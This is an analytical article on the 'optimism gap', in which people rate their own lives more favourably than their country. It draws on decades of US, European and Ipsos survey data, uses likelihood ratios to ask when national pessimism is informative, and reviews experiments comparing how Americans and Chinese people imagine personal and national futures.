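# The optimism gap: why people rate their own lives well and their country badly, and what the difference can tell us

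## What the optimism gap is and what it would mean for it to be informative

Suppose a woman tells a household survey that she is "doing okay" financially, then rates the national economy "poor" a few questions later. Many Americans give similar answers. In the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, as Dan Burns reported, 73% of adults said they were at least doing okay and 26% called the national economy good or excellent. At least 47% must therefore have said they were doing okay without rating the economy good or excellent.

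The optimism gap is the difference between how favourably people judge their own lives and how favourably they judge their country or the world. In surveys, an own-life rating is a respondent's answer about their own life, finances or prospects, and a national judgment is their answer about the state or direction of their country. The World Economic Forum's *Local optimism and national pessimism, or why we're all above average* (2018) describes the gap in both rich and poor countries, where people are content with their families and neighbourhoods and hopeful about their own futures, but gloomy about their country and the world.

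People may overrate their own lives, underrate their country, or be right about both, since most lives can go well for some time in a country whose institutions are getting worse. The gap alone does not show which is true. Anyone using these surveys needs to know whether the low ratings of the country are informative, meaning that they should change our estimate of how the country is doing.

### From Cantril's ladder to Whitman's book

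Researchers measured the optimism gap well before it had a name. Hadley Cantril, an American analyst of public opinion, used a question about a ladder with steps from 0 to 10. In *Self-Anchoring Scaling*, Kilpatrick and Cantril (1960) asked 100 adults where they stood at present on a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. The scale is "self-anchoring" because each respondent decides what the best and worst lives would be. Cantril (1965), in *The Pattern of Human Concerns*, used the same device for nations. In 1959 interviewers asked 1,549 Americans to place the United States on a ladder with their greatest hopes for the country at the top and their worst fears at the bottom.

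Because both answers use the same eleven-step scale, an analyst can subtract one from the other, but a step may not be the same size in both. A 7 for one's life and a 7 for one's country each depend on the range of possibilities the respondent can imagine, which may be wider for one than for the other.

Gallup repeated both ladders over the next three decades, and the Pew Research Center's *The Optimism Gap Grows* (1997) added a survey of 1,204 adults from late 1996. These are the average ratings from five of the surveys:

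| Survey | Own life today | Country today | Own life in five years | Country in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| September 1964 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| April 1974 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| March 1985 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| November 1996 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

In 1959 there was no gap in ratings of the present. By 1974, during the Watergate scandal, the gap had reached 1.8 steps, almost entirely because the national rating fell. Pew called the 1996 gap "unprecedented", which is true only of expectations. People expected their own lives to be 2.0 steps above the country in five years, compared with an earlier maximum of 1.6. The gap in ratings of the present was 1.3 steps, the same as in 1981. The survey had also changed by 1996. The top of the national ladder now stood for "the best possible situation for our country" instead of the respondent's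 greatest hopes, and interviews took place by telephone instead of on the doorstep. Those changes probably cannot explain the fall in the national rating from 6.7 to 5.4, but they are a reason not to read much into a change of 0.1 or 0.2 steps.

Commentators noticed the pattern early. Time's *A Different Fourth* described *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, a study that drew on Gallup data from the Vietnam War years. In it, most Americans were content with their personal situations, but many felt the country had slid backward in five years, and nearly half thought national tensions might lead to "a real breakdown".

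Interviews by the journalist Nicholas Lemann illustrate the gap on a smaller scale. According to Patheos' *Why We're So Pessimistic*, a 2011 excerpt from the book *Upside*, Lemann found an archive of photographs from the 1940s and interviewed many of the people in them four decades later. Almost all said their own lives had improved over that time, but the great majority thought American life as a whole had got worse. The photographs are probably from the Standard Oil collection, which Lemann used for his book *Out of the Forties* (published in 1983, according to Sims's 2011 *An interview with Nicholas Lemann*). The story can't be used to measure the gap, because Patheos doesn't give the number of interviews or the questions asked.

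The same excerpt credits the writer David Whitman with the label "optimism gap". Whitman (1998) used it as the title of a book, *The Optimism Gap: The I'm OK–They're Not Syndrome and the Myth of American Decline*, but Pew had already put the phrase at the head of its report in January 1997. A month before that, U.S. News & World Report ran an article headlined "I'm OK, you're not". Scott Winship, quoted in The American Prospect's *Talkin' Bout My Generation*, illustrates the gap with people who think that the school system is a mess but their own children's school is fine, and that politicians are corrupt except for their own. He concludes that Americans see their own situation accurately and misperceive the economy at large.

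The gap alone doesn't support that conclusion. "Syndrome" and "myth" imply that the national judgment is the faulty one, which an analyst can establish only by checking it against something other than the respondents' own lives. Lemann tried to do this in *It's Not as Bad as You Think It Is* (Washington Monthly, 1997). He went through the usual list of social problems, found none rising dramatically and several falling, and described the sense of social crisis as "floating free of reality". But one of his explanations was that crime, divorce and drug use had risen most steeply in the 1970s and the country's leaders were only then absorbing it. If he was right, the gloom of the 1990s was a poor guide to current conditions because it was a very late but fair response to those of the 1970s.

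### Which answers can be compared

Surveys ask people to rate their own lives, their local area, their country and the world. Ritchie, in *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, pictures these as nested circles around a person, who has less direct knowledge of each wider circle. We know our own history in detail and our town from walking around it, but we know the country mostly through the news. The pollster Humphrey Taylor, whom Patheos quotes, similarly described two Americas, one that people know personally and like, and another that they see on television. The local area is a useful intermediate case because residents have some first-hand evidence about it but aren't judging themselves. If people rate their town about as well as their own lives but rate the country lower, vanity is not enough to explain the gap.

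A second distinction, between level and trend questions, causes more trouble in practice. A level question is about how good things are now, while a trend question is about whether they are getting better or worse. The answers can point in opposite directions, since a rich man may be losing money and a poor one gaining it. Comparing a level answer with a trend answer can therefore produce a gap even when the two do not conflict.

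Pew's 1996 questionnaire contains a clear example. For each of seventeen problems, interviewers first asked whether the country was "making progress in this area", "losing ground" or staying about the same. They then asked, "how much do problems in this area affect you personally?" On crime, 61% said the country was losing ground and 27% said crime affected them a lot. These figures differ by 34 points, but the national answer is about a trend and the personal answer is about a level. Someone can consistently say that the country is losing ground on crime and that crime doesn't affect her much, because crime might be rising from a low base or in places where she does not live. The size of the gap also depends partly on which answers the analyst counts. Adding the 30% who said crime affected them "somewhat" raises the personal figure to 57% and shrinks the gap to 4 points. On pollution, the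 same method reverses the gap, since 30% said the country was losing ground and 60% said pollution affected them a lot or somewhat.

Recent polling on the economy shows how much results can depend on whether people are asked about current conditions or the trend. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in April 2026 whether their financial situation was getting better or worse, 55% said worse. But relatively few called their finances poor, according to Gallup findings reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Americans' 9 Biggest Financial Worries* (2026). For the national economy, *Americans are unhappy about the economy and reeling from high prices* (Guskin, 2026) gives Gallup's April figures as 47% "poor" and 73% "getting worse".

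The gap between the two trend questions is 18 points, since 73% of Americans say the economy is getting worse and 55% say the same of their own finances. Comparing a level with a trend gives a different result. The gap is much larger if we compare the few who call their finances poor with the 73% who see a worsening economy. If we compare the 47% who call the economy poor with the 55% whose own finances are getting worse, Americans seem gloomier about themselves than about the country. Gallup's Economic Confidence Index combines the national level and trend questions, so neither personal question alone is a proper counterpart to it.

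Matched questions avoid this problem because they use the same wording, period and answer scale, and differ only in whom they ask about. Pew asked such a pair in 1996 about the outlook for the year 2000. It found that 79% of respondents were very or somewhat optimistic about their own future and 67% about the future of the United States. That gap of 12 points is much smaller than the one in the crime figures. Many familiar comparisons use questions that aren't matched. Pew found that 51% of parents expected their own children to grow up better off, while 38% of adults expected this of most children in the country, but the first question went only to parents and the second to everyone. The woman at the beginning was also answering unmatched questions because, as Ritchie notes, "doing okay" and "good" need not mean the same thing.

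Matching the wording does not remove every problem, because lives follow a normal course that countries do not. Most of the people Lemann interviewed had presumably spent the intervening forty years earning, marrying and settling down, and would have reported progress in their own lives even if the country had stood still. Pew's ladder averages suggest how large this effect is. People under 30 put their own lives at 4.8 five years earlier, 6.3 now and 8.4 five years ahead. People aged 50 and over gave 6.7, 6.9 and 6.8. Both groups saw little movement in the country. The gap in expectations was therefore 3.1 steps among the young and 0.8 among the older group, and a good part of that difference comes from being young. Level questions have the same problem to a lesser degree.

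### When an answer should change our minds

An answer is diagnostic of decline if it is more likely when a decline is real than when it is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if a decline is real, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means that the observation carries no information, however many people agree and however strongly they feel. The rule for updating is simplest in odds:

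odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a particular decline is real, the odds are 1 to 9. A poll result with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 changes the odds to 1.1 to 9, which raises the probability only to 1.1/10.1, or about 11%. With a ratio of 5, the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability 5/14, or about 36%. That is still less than an even chance, but it would justify investigating.

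When most people say the country is getting worse almost every year, their answer is weak evidence of a real decline. If a majority says so in 90% of the years in which nothing is seriously wrong, then even if a majority always says so during a real decline, the answer is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely in a bad year as in a good one. For that ratio to reach 5, a majority would have to say so in no more than a fifth of good years. The rare cheerful answer can be more informative. If it occurs in 10% of good years and only 1% of bad ones, hearing it lowers the probability of a decline from 10% to about 1%. A public that nearly always complains may therefore give useful reassurance when it stops.

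A large sample does not make up for a weak likelihood ratio when the respondents have all watched the same news, because their answers are not independent. A thousand such respondents may provide closer to one observation's worth of evidence than a thousand. If the observations were independent, ten with a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 2.6, and a thousand would settle nearly any question.

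The evidence so far concerns how pessimistic people are at a given moment. Changes in pessimism over time are separate and potentially much better evidence. Between September 1964 and April 1974, the average American rating of the country fell by 1.7 steps, while the own-life rating fell by 0.3. A constant habit of complaining could not produce that difference. But the national rating was back to 5.5 by January 1976, so the fall looks more like a response to a scandal than to a lasting decline. Anyone who cites a fall in ratings as evidence of decline therefore has to say which decline they mean. Politics can also affect the ratings. In 1972, Republicans and Democrats expected nearly the same future for the country (6.6 and 6.3), but in 1996, just after Bill Clinton's re-election, their averages were 5.0 and 6.4. Some of the change in any year may therefore reflect which party lost.

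Differences between countries may also be informative, even if dissatisfaction is normal. In a 2010 Pew survey of 22 countries, reported by Patheos, about half or more of the public was dissatisfied with the country's direction in every country except China, where 9% were. Such differences are informative only if people in different countries use the answer scale in roughly the same way and feel equally free to criticise, and the second condition is doubtful for China in particular.

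A belief that is nearly always gloomy can still be informative in principle, mostly when it changes over time or differs from one case to another. We can test whether people's judgments of their country are in fact informative by comparing them with independent records, which exist for crime and the economy. This is harder for a decline that nobody yet records well. One possible example is a gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, which might show in public institutions well before it showed in anyone's private life.

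## How large the gap is, and where it shrinks or disappears

The broadest recent comparison on matched questions comes from the polling company Ipsos. For Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), 23,642 online adults under 75 in 30 countries answered questions between 27 October and 4 November 2025. They agreed or disagreed that "2025 was a bad year for my country" and that "2025 was a bad year for me and my family". On average, 66% agreed about their country and 50% about themselves, a gap of 16 points. Individual countries differ widely, as these ten show:

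| Country | Bad year for my country | Bad year for me and my family | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 85% | 45% | 40 |
| Great Britain | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| Netherlands | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Germany | 71% | 46% | 25 |
| South Korea | 85% | 66% | 19 |
| United States | 68% | 52% | 16 |
| Malaysia | 47% | 42% | 5 |
| Argentina | 68% | 67% | 1 |
| India | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Singapore | 45% | 48% | −3 |

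Ritchie, who plotted the results for all 30 countries, counts Singapore as the only exception. India should probably count as another, since its two figures are equal to the nearest percent. Singapore's 3-point difference may be chance, because the survey averaged only about 790 respondents per country. The yearly changes that Ipsos lists imply that about 47% of Singaporeans had called 2024 bad for the country and 45% bad for themselves, which is the usual order. In India the 2024 figures were about 71% and 61%, so a gap of about 10 points closed within a year.

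The gap can be small because relatively few people think their country had a bad year, or because many people had a bad year themselves. In Singapore, fewer than half thought the country had had a bad year. In Argentina, about two thirds thought so, and almost as many had had a bad year themselves. South Koreans were as gloomy about their country as the French, but their gap was less than half as large because 66% of them had a bad year personally.

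The question format may also make the gap look smaller, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. If a fifth of a sample agreed with everything, a true gap of 20 points among the rest would appear as 16. India's answers fit this pattern, since 62% agreed with each of the gloomy statements and 85% agreed that they were optimistic about 2026. But this is weak evidence, since people can also hope for a better year because the last one was bad.

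### Household finances and national economies in Europe

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, avoids the problem by offering a scale instead of a statement. The factsheet for its latest standard round, Eurobarometer (2026), gives 26,415 interviews in the 27 member states between 12 March and 5 April 2026. Respondents judged the current situation of the national economy and of their household's finances, each as very good, rather good, rather bad or very bad. They then said whether the next twelve months would be better, worse or the same for each. These are some of the results in the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026):

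| | National economy good now | Household finances good now | Economy will get worse | Household finances will get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU average | 38% | 75% | 44% | 21% |
| Denmark | 92% | 90% | 32% | 7% |
| Luxembourg | 89% | 92% | 39% | 18% |
| Netherlands | 77% | 89% | 62% | 16% |
| Poland | 68% | 79% | 27% | 21% |
| Germany | 32% | 80% | 55% | 21% |
| Finland | 22% | 87% | 40% | 6% |
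| France | 19% | 72% | 49% | 23% |
| Greece | 15% | 53% | 56% | 38% |

The gap in ratings of the present is 37 points across the EU, more than twice the Ipsos average. The two surveys measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't mean Europeans are unusual.

Denmark and Finland have almost the same household ratings but opposite national ones, so Denmark has no gap in ratings of the present and Finland has the largest in the EU, at 65 points. In Finland, 48% named unemployment as one of the two most important issues facing the country, compared with 8% across the EU. Only 8% of Finns thought the national employment situation was good, but 75% said their own job situation was good. One would expect these answers if a minority of Finns had lost their jobs and the rest were aware of it.

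The gap varies between EU countries mostly because views of the national economy do. The share of people who call the national economy good ranges over 77 points, from Greece to Denmark, while the share who call their household finances good ranges over 39 points. People in financial difficulty are also less likely to be satisfied with their own lives. The European Parliament's *EU-wide survey* (2026), a separate survey from the same spring, found that 83% of people were satisfied with their quality of life, compared with only 40% of those who have difficulty paying their bills most of the time.

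Distance alone can't explain why people think badly of their country, because Eurobarometer respondents rated the economy of Europe, which is further away, more highly than their own country's. On the same scale, 44% called the European economy good, compared with 38% for their national economy. The European economy was rated higher in 17 of the 27 countries, by 22 points in Greece and 26 in Finland. Danes, Swedes and Luxembourgers rated their own economy well above Europe's.

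### The Dutch series

The Netherlands has studied its optimism gap for longer than most countries. The sociologist Paul Schnabel reviewed decades of Dutch opinion data for a 2018 book, *I'm Fine, But We're Not Doing Well*. According to Ritchie, Schnabel found that people were consistently happy with their own lives but always thought the country was doing poorly. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP), which advises the government, has surveyed public opinion continuously since 2008.

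The SCP has not always found the Dutch pessimistic about their country. In late 2017 only 35% thought it was heading in the right direction, but a few months later 49% did. DutchNews' *Optimists outstrip pessimists as confidence in the Netherlands soars* (2018) noted that this was the first time in ten years that optimists had outnumbered pessimists. They still did in 2020, by about 45% to 40%, according to NL Times' *Many Netherlands residents somber about the direction of the country* (2023). By autumn 2022, however, 62% thought things were going wrong, up from 46% in the previous survey, and almost half of those pessimists mentioned politics. Yet about 85% said they were happy, according to the headline of NL Times' *Some 85% say they're happy, but 62% think the Netherlands is headed* (2023). In 2025, after the government had fallen, 59% thought the country was going in the wrong direction,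 according to NL Times' *Survey*.

A second difficulty is that the happiness question measures a level, while the "wrong direction" question measures a trend. Eurobarometer asked the Dutch a level question about their country in October and November 2025, and 65% called the general situation in the Netherlands good. In some of the same weeks, 60% of Dutch respondents in the Ipsos survey agreed that it had been a bad year for the country. Many Dutch people apparently think their country is good but getting worse.

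In the half-year to spring 2026, Dutch views of the country's present situation and of its economic future moved further apart. The share who called the country's situation good rose by 14 points to 79%, while the share who expected the economy to get worse rose by 28 points to 62%. Expectations may simply have worsened in response to events, since the share who named conflict in the Middle East among the country's main issues rose by 17 points and the share who named prices rose by 10.

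The SCP has also asked the public whether national discontent is just grumbling by people who are otherwise happy. In SCP's *Burgerperspectieven 2024* (2024), respondents in surveys and focus groups brought up the Dutch culture of complaint themselves, but most thought it was unfair to accuse them of it. They said they had real worries about the future, about other people and in some cases about their own lives. People are not neutral judges of whether they complain too much, so this is weak evidence that their view of the country is accurate, but it does suggest that they mean what they say.

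### Personal satisfaction in the United States

In January 2025, Gallup found that 81% of US adults were very or somewhat satisfied with their personal lives, while 77% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. At most 23% were satisfied with the country, so the gap was at least 58 points. On the matched Ipsos questions later that year, the American gap was 16 points. Part of the reason may be that people asked about "the way things are going" judge the country's direction, and perhaps its government, while people asked about their personal lives come closer to rating how good their lives are now.

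Gallup's measure of personal satisfaction has varied fairly little, from a low of 73% in July 1979, during the energy crisis, to a high of 90% in January 2020. In recent years it has mostly stayed between 78% and 85%. But the share of people who were *very* satisfied had fallen to 44% by January 2025, the lowest on record.

A year later the national rating had recovered somewhat. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life* (2026), which draws on Gallup's January polls, reports that 34% of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going. The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think the country's best days are behind us* (2026) gives 29% for the same month. Satisfaction with personal life had probably not fallen sharply, since even among Democrats it was 80%, a record low for them and 12 points below Republicans. If so, the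 American gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026 mainly because more people were satisfied with the country.

Brookings also reports that satisfaction with "overall quality of life" was at a record low of 64%. Many respondents may have taken this question to be about life in the country, since the January poll is about various aspects of American society, so the result may not show a fall in how people rate their own lives. That reading would also help explain why the parties were 46 points apart on the question.

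### Whether falling personal hopes are closing the gap

Americans' hopes for their own futures have fallen more clearly than their satisfaction with the present. Gallup asks people to rate their lives now and in about five years on a scale from 0 to 10, and counts those who rate the future 8 or higher as optimists. In 2025 about 59% were optimists by this measure, the lowest share since Gallup began asking the question almost twenty years earlier (Sanders, 2026, *What a new Gallup poll shows about the depth of Americans' gloom*, Associated Press). The figure is based on 22,125 interviews over four quarters, so sampling error is a minor concern.

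The measure is based on the level people expect their lives to reach, not on whether they expect improvement. Someone who rates life at 9 now and expects it to fall to 8 counts as an optimist, while someone who expects to climb from 4 to 7 does not. The Washington Times (2026) therefore misdescribed the measure as the share who "expected a better life in five years".

Americans rated their current lives slightly higher in 2025 than in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but far fewer expected a very good life later. The share with that expectation was 68.3% in 2020, according to the Washington Times, and 59.2% in 2025, according to Gallup's summary, relayed in beSpacific's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low* (2026). Most of the decline came between 2021 and 2023, with a further 3.5 points between 2024 and 2025. The share who gave their current life at least a 7 rose from 59.5% in 2020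 to 64.8% in 2024, then fell to 62.1% in 2025.

This question covers only the respondent's own life, so a fall in its ratings narrows the gap only if expectations for the country fall less. That does not seem to have happened. In December 2025, Gallup's respondents were considerably more negative about the coming year than they had been a year before, with positive predictions down by 11 to 18 points on some subjects. A rise in the stock market was the only favourable outcome that a majority expected. The predictions and the life ratings use different scales, so the sizes of the two falls can't be compared directly, but there is no sign here that lower life ratings are narrowing the gap.

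In the EU, the gap between the share of people who expected the national economy to get worse and the share who expected this of their household finances widened from 18 to 23 points between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The national share rose by 9 points and the household share by 4. By contrast, the Ipsos averages show some narrowing since the pandemic. In 2020, 90% called it a bad year for their country and 70% a bad year for themselves, a gap of 20 points, compared with 16 in 2025. Both answers became more favourable, but the national one improved more.

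Personal hopes have also weakened internationally, although less than in the American data. The share of people who told Ipsos they were optimistic about the coming year dropped to 65% at the end of 2022 and had recovered only to 71% three years later. If personal hopes kept falling while national hopes stayed at the same low level, the gap would close. It is safer to track the two ratings separately, because an analyst who tracked only the gap would mistake this for good news.

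### Poorer countries and places where people praise the nation

Many writers expect the gap to be smaller in poorer and faster-growing countries, where people have recently seen living standards rise. Ritchie cites a 2015 YouGov survey that asked more than 18,000 adults whether the world was getting better or worse. People in rich countries were gloomier, and only a few percent of those in France, Australia, Germany and Great Britain thought the world was improving. But that question was about the world, so the answers don't show how differently people rate their own lives and their country.

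In the Ipsos survey, the gap averages 12 points in the eleven middle-income countries (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye) and 19 points in the other nineteen. The gap is smaller in the middle-income countries because more people there said they had had a bad year personally, an average of 55% compared with 47% in the richer group. The two groups judged their countries almost identically, with 67% and 66% saying it had been a bad year for the nation.

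People in poorer countries show their optimism when asked about the future. In Indonesia, 90% expected 2026 to be a better year for themselves, and 84% thought their compatriots would start to feel more optimistic about the long term. In France the figures were 41% and 17%. Türkiye is an exception among the eleven, at 63% and 45%. The two statements are not matched, so they can't measure the gap, but they show that hope for oneself and hope for one's country are often high or low together. All these figures need caution because an online panel in India or Indonesia probably reaches people who are richer and more urban than average.

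Within the EU, poorer countries do not consistently have smaller gaps between ratings of household finances and ratings of the national economy. Poland, which has grown quickly, has a small gap of 11 points, but Latvia and Slovakia have gaps of 49 and 48, about the same as Germany's. The smallest gaps are in Denmark and Luxembourg, which are among the richest members.

Some of the most favourable national judgments come from Asia. For *What Worries the World* (2026), Ipsos asked 25,270 adults in 30 countries around the turn of the year whether their country was heading in the right direction or was "off on the wrong track". On average, 41% chose the right direction. The highest figures were 82% in Singapore and 69% in both India and Malaysia, according to the trade magazine Autocar Pro (2026).

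People in such places may not answer freely. Someone who is afraid to criticise the government has much less reason to hide a bad year at home. Fear would therefore raise people's ratings of the country without changing how they rate their own lives, and the gap would shrink or reverse even if they privately thought as the French do.

The evidence that restrictions on speech make people describe their country more favorably is mixed. In Singapore, 45% said the country had had a bad year, and in Türkiye, where the state prosecutes journalists and opposition politicians, 80% said so. Such restrictions are evidently not enough to produce cheerful answers. But people can call a year bad without blaming anyone, while judging the country's direction is closer to judging its leaders, so they may answer that question more carefully. That could be why 69% of Indians approved of their country's direction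 only weeks after 62% had called the year bad, although people can also sincerely believe both.

A list experiment would be a better test. Researchers give half of a sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view. Without such a test, Singapore and Malaysia are only possible exceptions to the pattern. China's low dissatisfaction in 2010 is even weaker evidence of an exception.

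### How far the pattern is robust

One robust result is that people usually judge their own situation more favourably than their country's when they answer matched questions about the present or the past year. In the spring 2026 Eurobarometer, this was true in 26 of the 27 EU members, with Denmark the exception, and in all eleven of the other countries and territories covered, where the gap ranged from 3 points in Montenegro to 53 points in the United Kingdom. It was also true in 28 of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2025.

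The gap in expectations is mainly in how many people expect things to get worse. In every EU country, more people expected this of the national economy than of their household finances, with gaps ranging from 6 points in Poland to 46 in the Netherlands. Even Denmark had a gap of 25 points on this question. But only 18% of Europeans expected their household finances to get better, compared with 16% for the economy. Few Europeans therefore fit the popular description of people who think their own lives are improving while the country declines. Most (59%) expected no change in their household finances, and many of them expected the country to do worse.

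Neither survey covers China or any of the world's poorest countries, so the claim can't yet extend to them.

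## What experiments on imagined futures show

Psychologists have studied the optimism gap by asking people to imagine events in their own future and in their country's, rather than to rate their country. They then compare the good events with the bad ones. Collective future thinking is the term for imagining events in the future of a group, usually one's nation. Research on it includes several studies from China and some experiments that bear on why the gap exists.

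### Counting good and bad events

Most of these experiments use a fluency task, in which people list as many good or bad events as they can in a fixed time. Clinical researchers first used it to study biases in how patients remember their lives and imagine their futures. Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, gave participants eight prompts, one for each combination of subject (oneself or one's country), period (past or future) and kind of event (positive or negative). Participants had one minute for each prompt, such as "Negative events in your own personal past", and each participant saw the prompts in a random order.

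Coders counted the separate events in each list, and the researchers calculated the share of events that were good:

share positive = good events / (good events + bad events)

Someone who lists three good and five bad events in the country's future has a share of 3/8, or 0.375. A share of 0.5 means good and bad events came to mind equally easily. A higher share is a positive lean, and a lower share is a negative one. The method avoids one weakness of Cantril's ladder, because respondents don't have to decide what a 7 means for a life and for a country.

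*Staying positive in a dystopian future* (Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar, 2018) was the first paper to compare personal and national futures in this way. Across its experiments, 691 participants listed what excited and worried them about each future. Americans listed more good than bad for themselves, but the reverse for their country. This pattern held across political affiliations in the American sample. It also appeared among Canadians, and held for both the near and distant future.

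This is a sharper contrast than most surveys show, because the balance tipped from mostly good to mostly bad.

### Personal futures in the pandemic

Yamashiro and colleagues collected their first sample between 26 March and 8 April 2020, just as COVID-19 restrictions began in the United States and Britain. After they removed people who had typed nonsense, 912 remained. These are the average numbers of events per list:

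| | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Own past | 4.05 | 3.19 |
| Own future | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Country's future (Americans) | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| Country's future (Britons) | 1.64 | 2.86 |

People no longer showed the usual positive lean when imagining their own futures. They listed as many bad events for their future as for their past, but about one fewer good event. The lists contained at least 950 direct mentions of the pandemic. Good events still made up a larger share of the lists for people's own futures (0.48) than for their country's (0.36), so the gap can exist without a rosy view of one's own life.

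The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the missing optimism, but the researchers had no matching sample from before it. Their participants were also 51 on average, and older participants listed a smaller share of good events in their own futures. The prompt didn't specify how far ahead to look, so a 75-year-old may have thought about illness and bereavement while a 25-year-old thought about a wedding. The correlation with age was small (−0.11), so age probably explains only a little of the result.

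In April 2022, when most restrictions were over, the researchers ran the task again on 101 people, 78 of them British. They expected the positive lean to return, but it didn't. Participants listed an average of 4.16 good and 4.47 bad events in their own futures, a share of 0.47. Yamashiro and colleagues treat this as a partial recovery because the negative lean was no longer statistically significant. But 0.47 is no higher than the earlier 0.48, and a lean that small is much harder to tell from chance with 101 people than with 912. For the country, the share was 0.32.

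The researchers also used the second sample to check whether thinking about the country had made people's thoughts about themselves more negative. Half of the participants saw the personal and national prompts mixed together, and half saw them in separate blocks. The arrangement made no reliable difference, but with about 50 people in each half, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect.

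Yamashiro and colleagues also tested whether people who see their own lives going downhill see their country the same way. For each person, they calculated how the share of good events changed from past to future, once for the self and once for the nation. In 2020 the two changes had a correlation of 0.08, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. In 2022 the correlation was 0.16, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

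I'd be wary of concluding that the two outlooks are independent.

Each person's score is noisy because it is based on a handful of events typed in a minute, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Other figures from the same participants show a closer link. In 2022, the proportion of good events people listed in their own future correlated with their hope for the nation's future (0.43) almost as strongly as the proportion they listed in the nation's future did (0.47). In 2020, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.33.

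### Americans without a negative lean, and the Chinese studies

People in Western samples commonly lean negative when they imagine their country's future, but this is not universal, even among Americans. In a 2020 study, Topçu and Hirst asked Americans to list events from the country's next fifty years, without specifying good or bad ones, and then rate each one. Hirst and Topçu (2023) report in *Scripts, Agents, and Interpretations* that participants in one of the experiments rated only 39% of the future events as negative.

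*Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reports a second American exception, with a much larger sample. In the summer of 2022, 862 Americans and 686 people in mainland China had four minutes to list events in their nation's future. They then rated how positive and how negative each event was on separate scales, and an event counted as good if its positive rating was higher. About 90% of the events the Chinese participants listed were good, compared with about half of those the Americans listed, who showed no significant lean either way. Because the total included neutral events, a share of one half means that good events were at least as common as bad ones.

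Yao and colleagues recruited similar numbers of African, Asian, European and Latino Americans, all aged 20 to 39 or at least 60, so the American sample was not a cross-section of the country. Older participants in both countries gave more positive answers.

Before imagining the future, participants had listed events from the past, and the share of good events on Americans' lists depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 66% when the prompt was about events that shaped America as a nation, 52% when it was about events every American should remember, and 28% when it was simply about the past year and the period ten or more years ago. In every group, about half of the imagined future events were good. Americans therefore appeared to see decline if they had first listed events that shaped the nation, and improvement if they had first listed events from the past year and from ten or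 more years ago.

Yao and colleagues did not ask about personal futures, so their Chinese results show optimism about the country but not whether there was a gap. Deng and colleagues asked about both. In a post about their study, *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, they report that Americans showed the familiar reversal, while people in China gave balanced answers about themselves and their country.

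Each of Deng's participants answered about both futures, which could have encouraged Chinese participants to make their answers consistent. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal*, avoided this by randomly assigning each person to imagine either their own future or China's. They tested 226 students at Peking University and 220 adults recruited online. Participants described one specific event for the next week, one for the next year and one for 10 to 15 years ahead, and rated each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

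Neither sample showed a gap. Averaged over the three periods, students rated personal events 5.2 and national events 5.3, and the other adults rated them 5.7 and 5.5. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that pressure to give acceptable answers can't explain this result, because random assignment meant that nobody was comparing self and country. But a person asked only about China may still hesitate to describe a bad future for it, and the researchers concede later in the paper that their design may only have reduced such pressure. The instructions may also have mattered, because the researchers asked for events that were plausible given the person's or the country's plans, and people mostly plan for things they want. Without a Western group given the same instructions, it is hard to know how much of the optimism came from the wording.

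The data also date from the summer to the winter of 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so they can't show what people in China expect now.

Across these studies, the result for the country's future varies with the way researchers asked for events:

| Study | Participants | Task | Country's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Americans, Canadians | Separate good and bad lists | Mostly bad |
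| Yamashiro and colleagues | Americans, Britons | Separate good and bad lists | Mostly bad |
| Deng and colleagues | Americans | Separate good and bad lists | Mostly bad |
| Deng and colleagues | Chinese | Separate good and bad lists | Balanced |
| Topçu and Hirst | Americans | One list, rated afterwards | No lean |
| Yao and colleagues | Americans | One list, rated afterwards | No lean |
| Yao and colleagues | Chinese | One list, rated afterwards | Mostly good |
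| Wang and colleagues | Chinese | One event per period, rated afterwards | Mostly good |

In both countries, people seem gloomier when they have to list good and bad events separately. Asking for worries may make people search for dangers they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. "Excited" is also a strong word for much good national news, such as stable prices. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Mert, Hou and Wang (2022) didn't ask for good or bad events either, and Yao and colleagues note that the American participants in that study still leaned negative. The difference between Chinese and American participants appears with both kinds of task.

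### Why the country's future might look worse

Shrikanth and colleagues concluded that people think about their own future and their country's in two distinct ways. The case of K.C., a patient with amnesia, fits this idea. He could not imagine events in his own future, but he could imagine events in his community's. However, both ways of thinking could be positive, so the distinction doesn't explain why thinking about the country's future tends to be negative, or why this is true in the United States and not in China.

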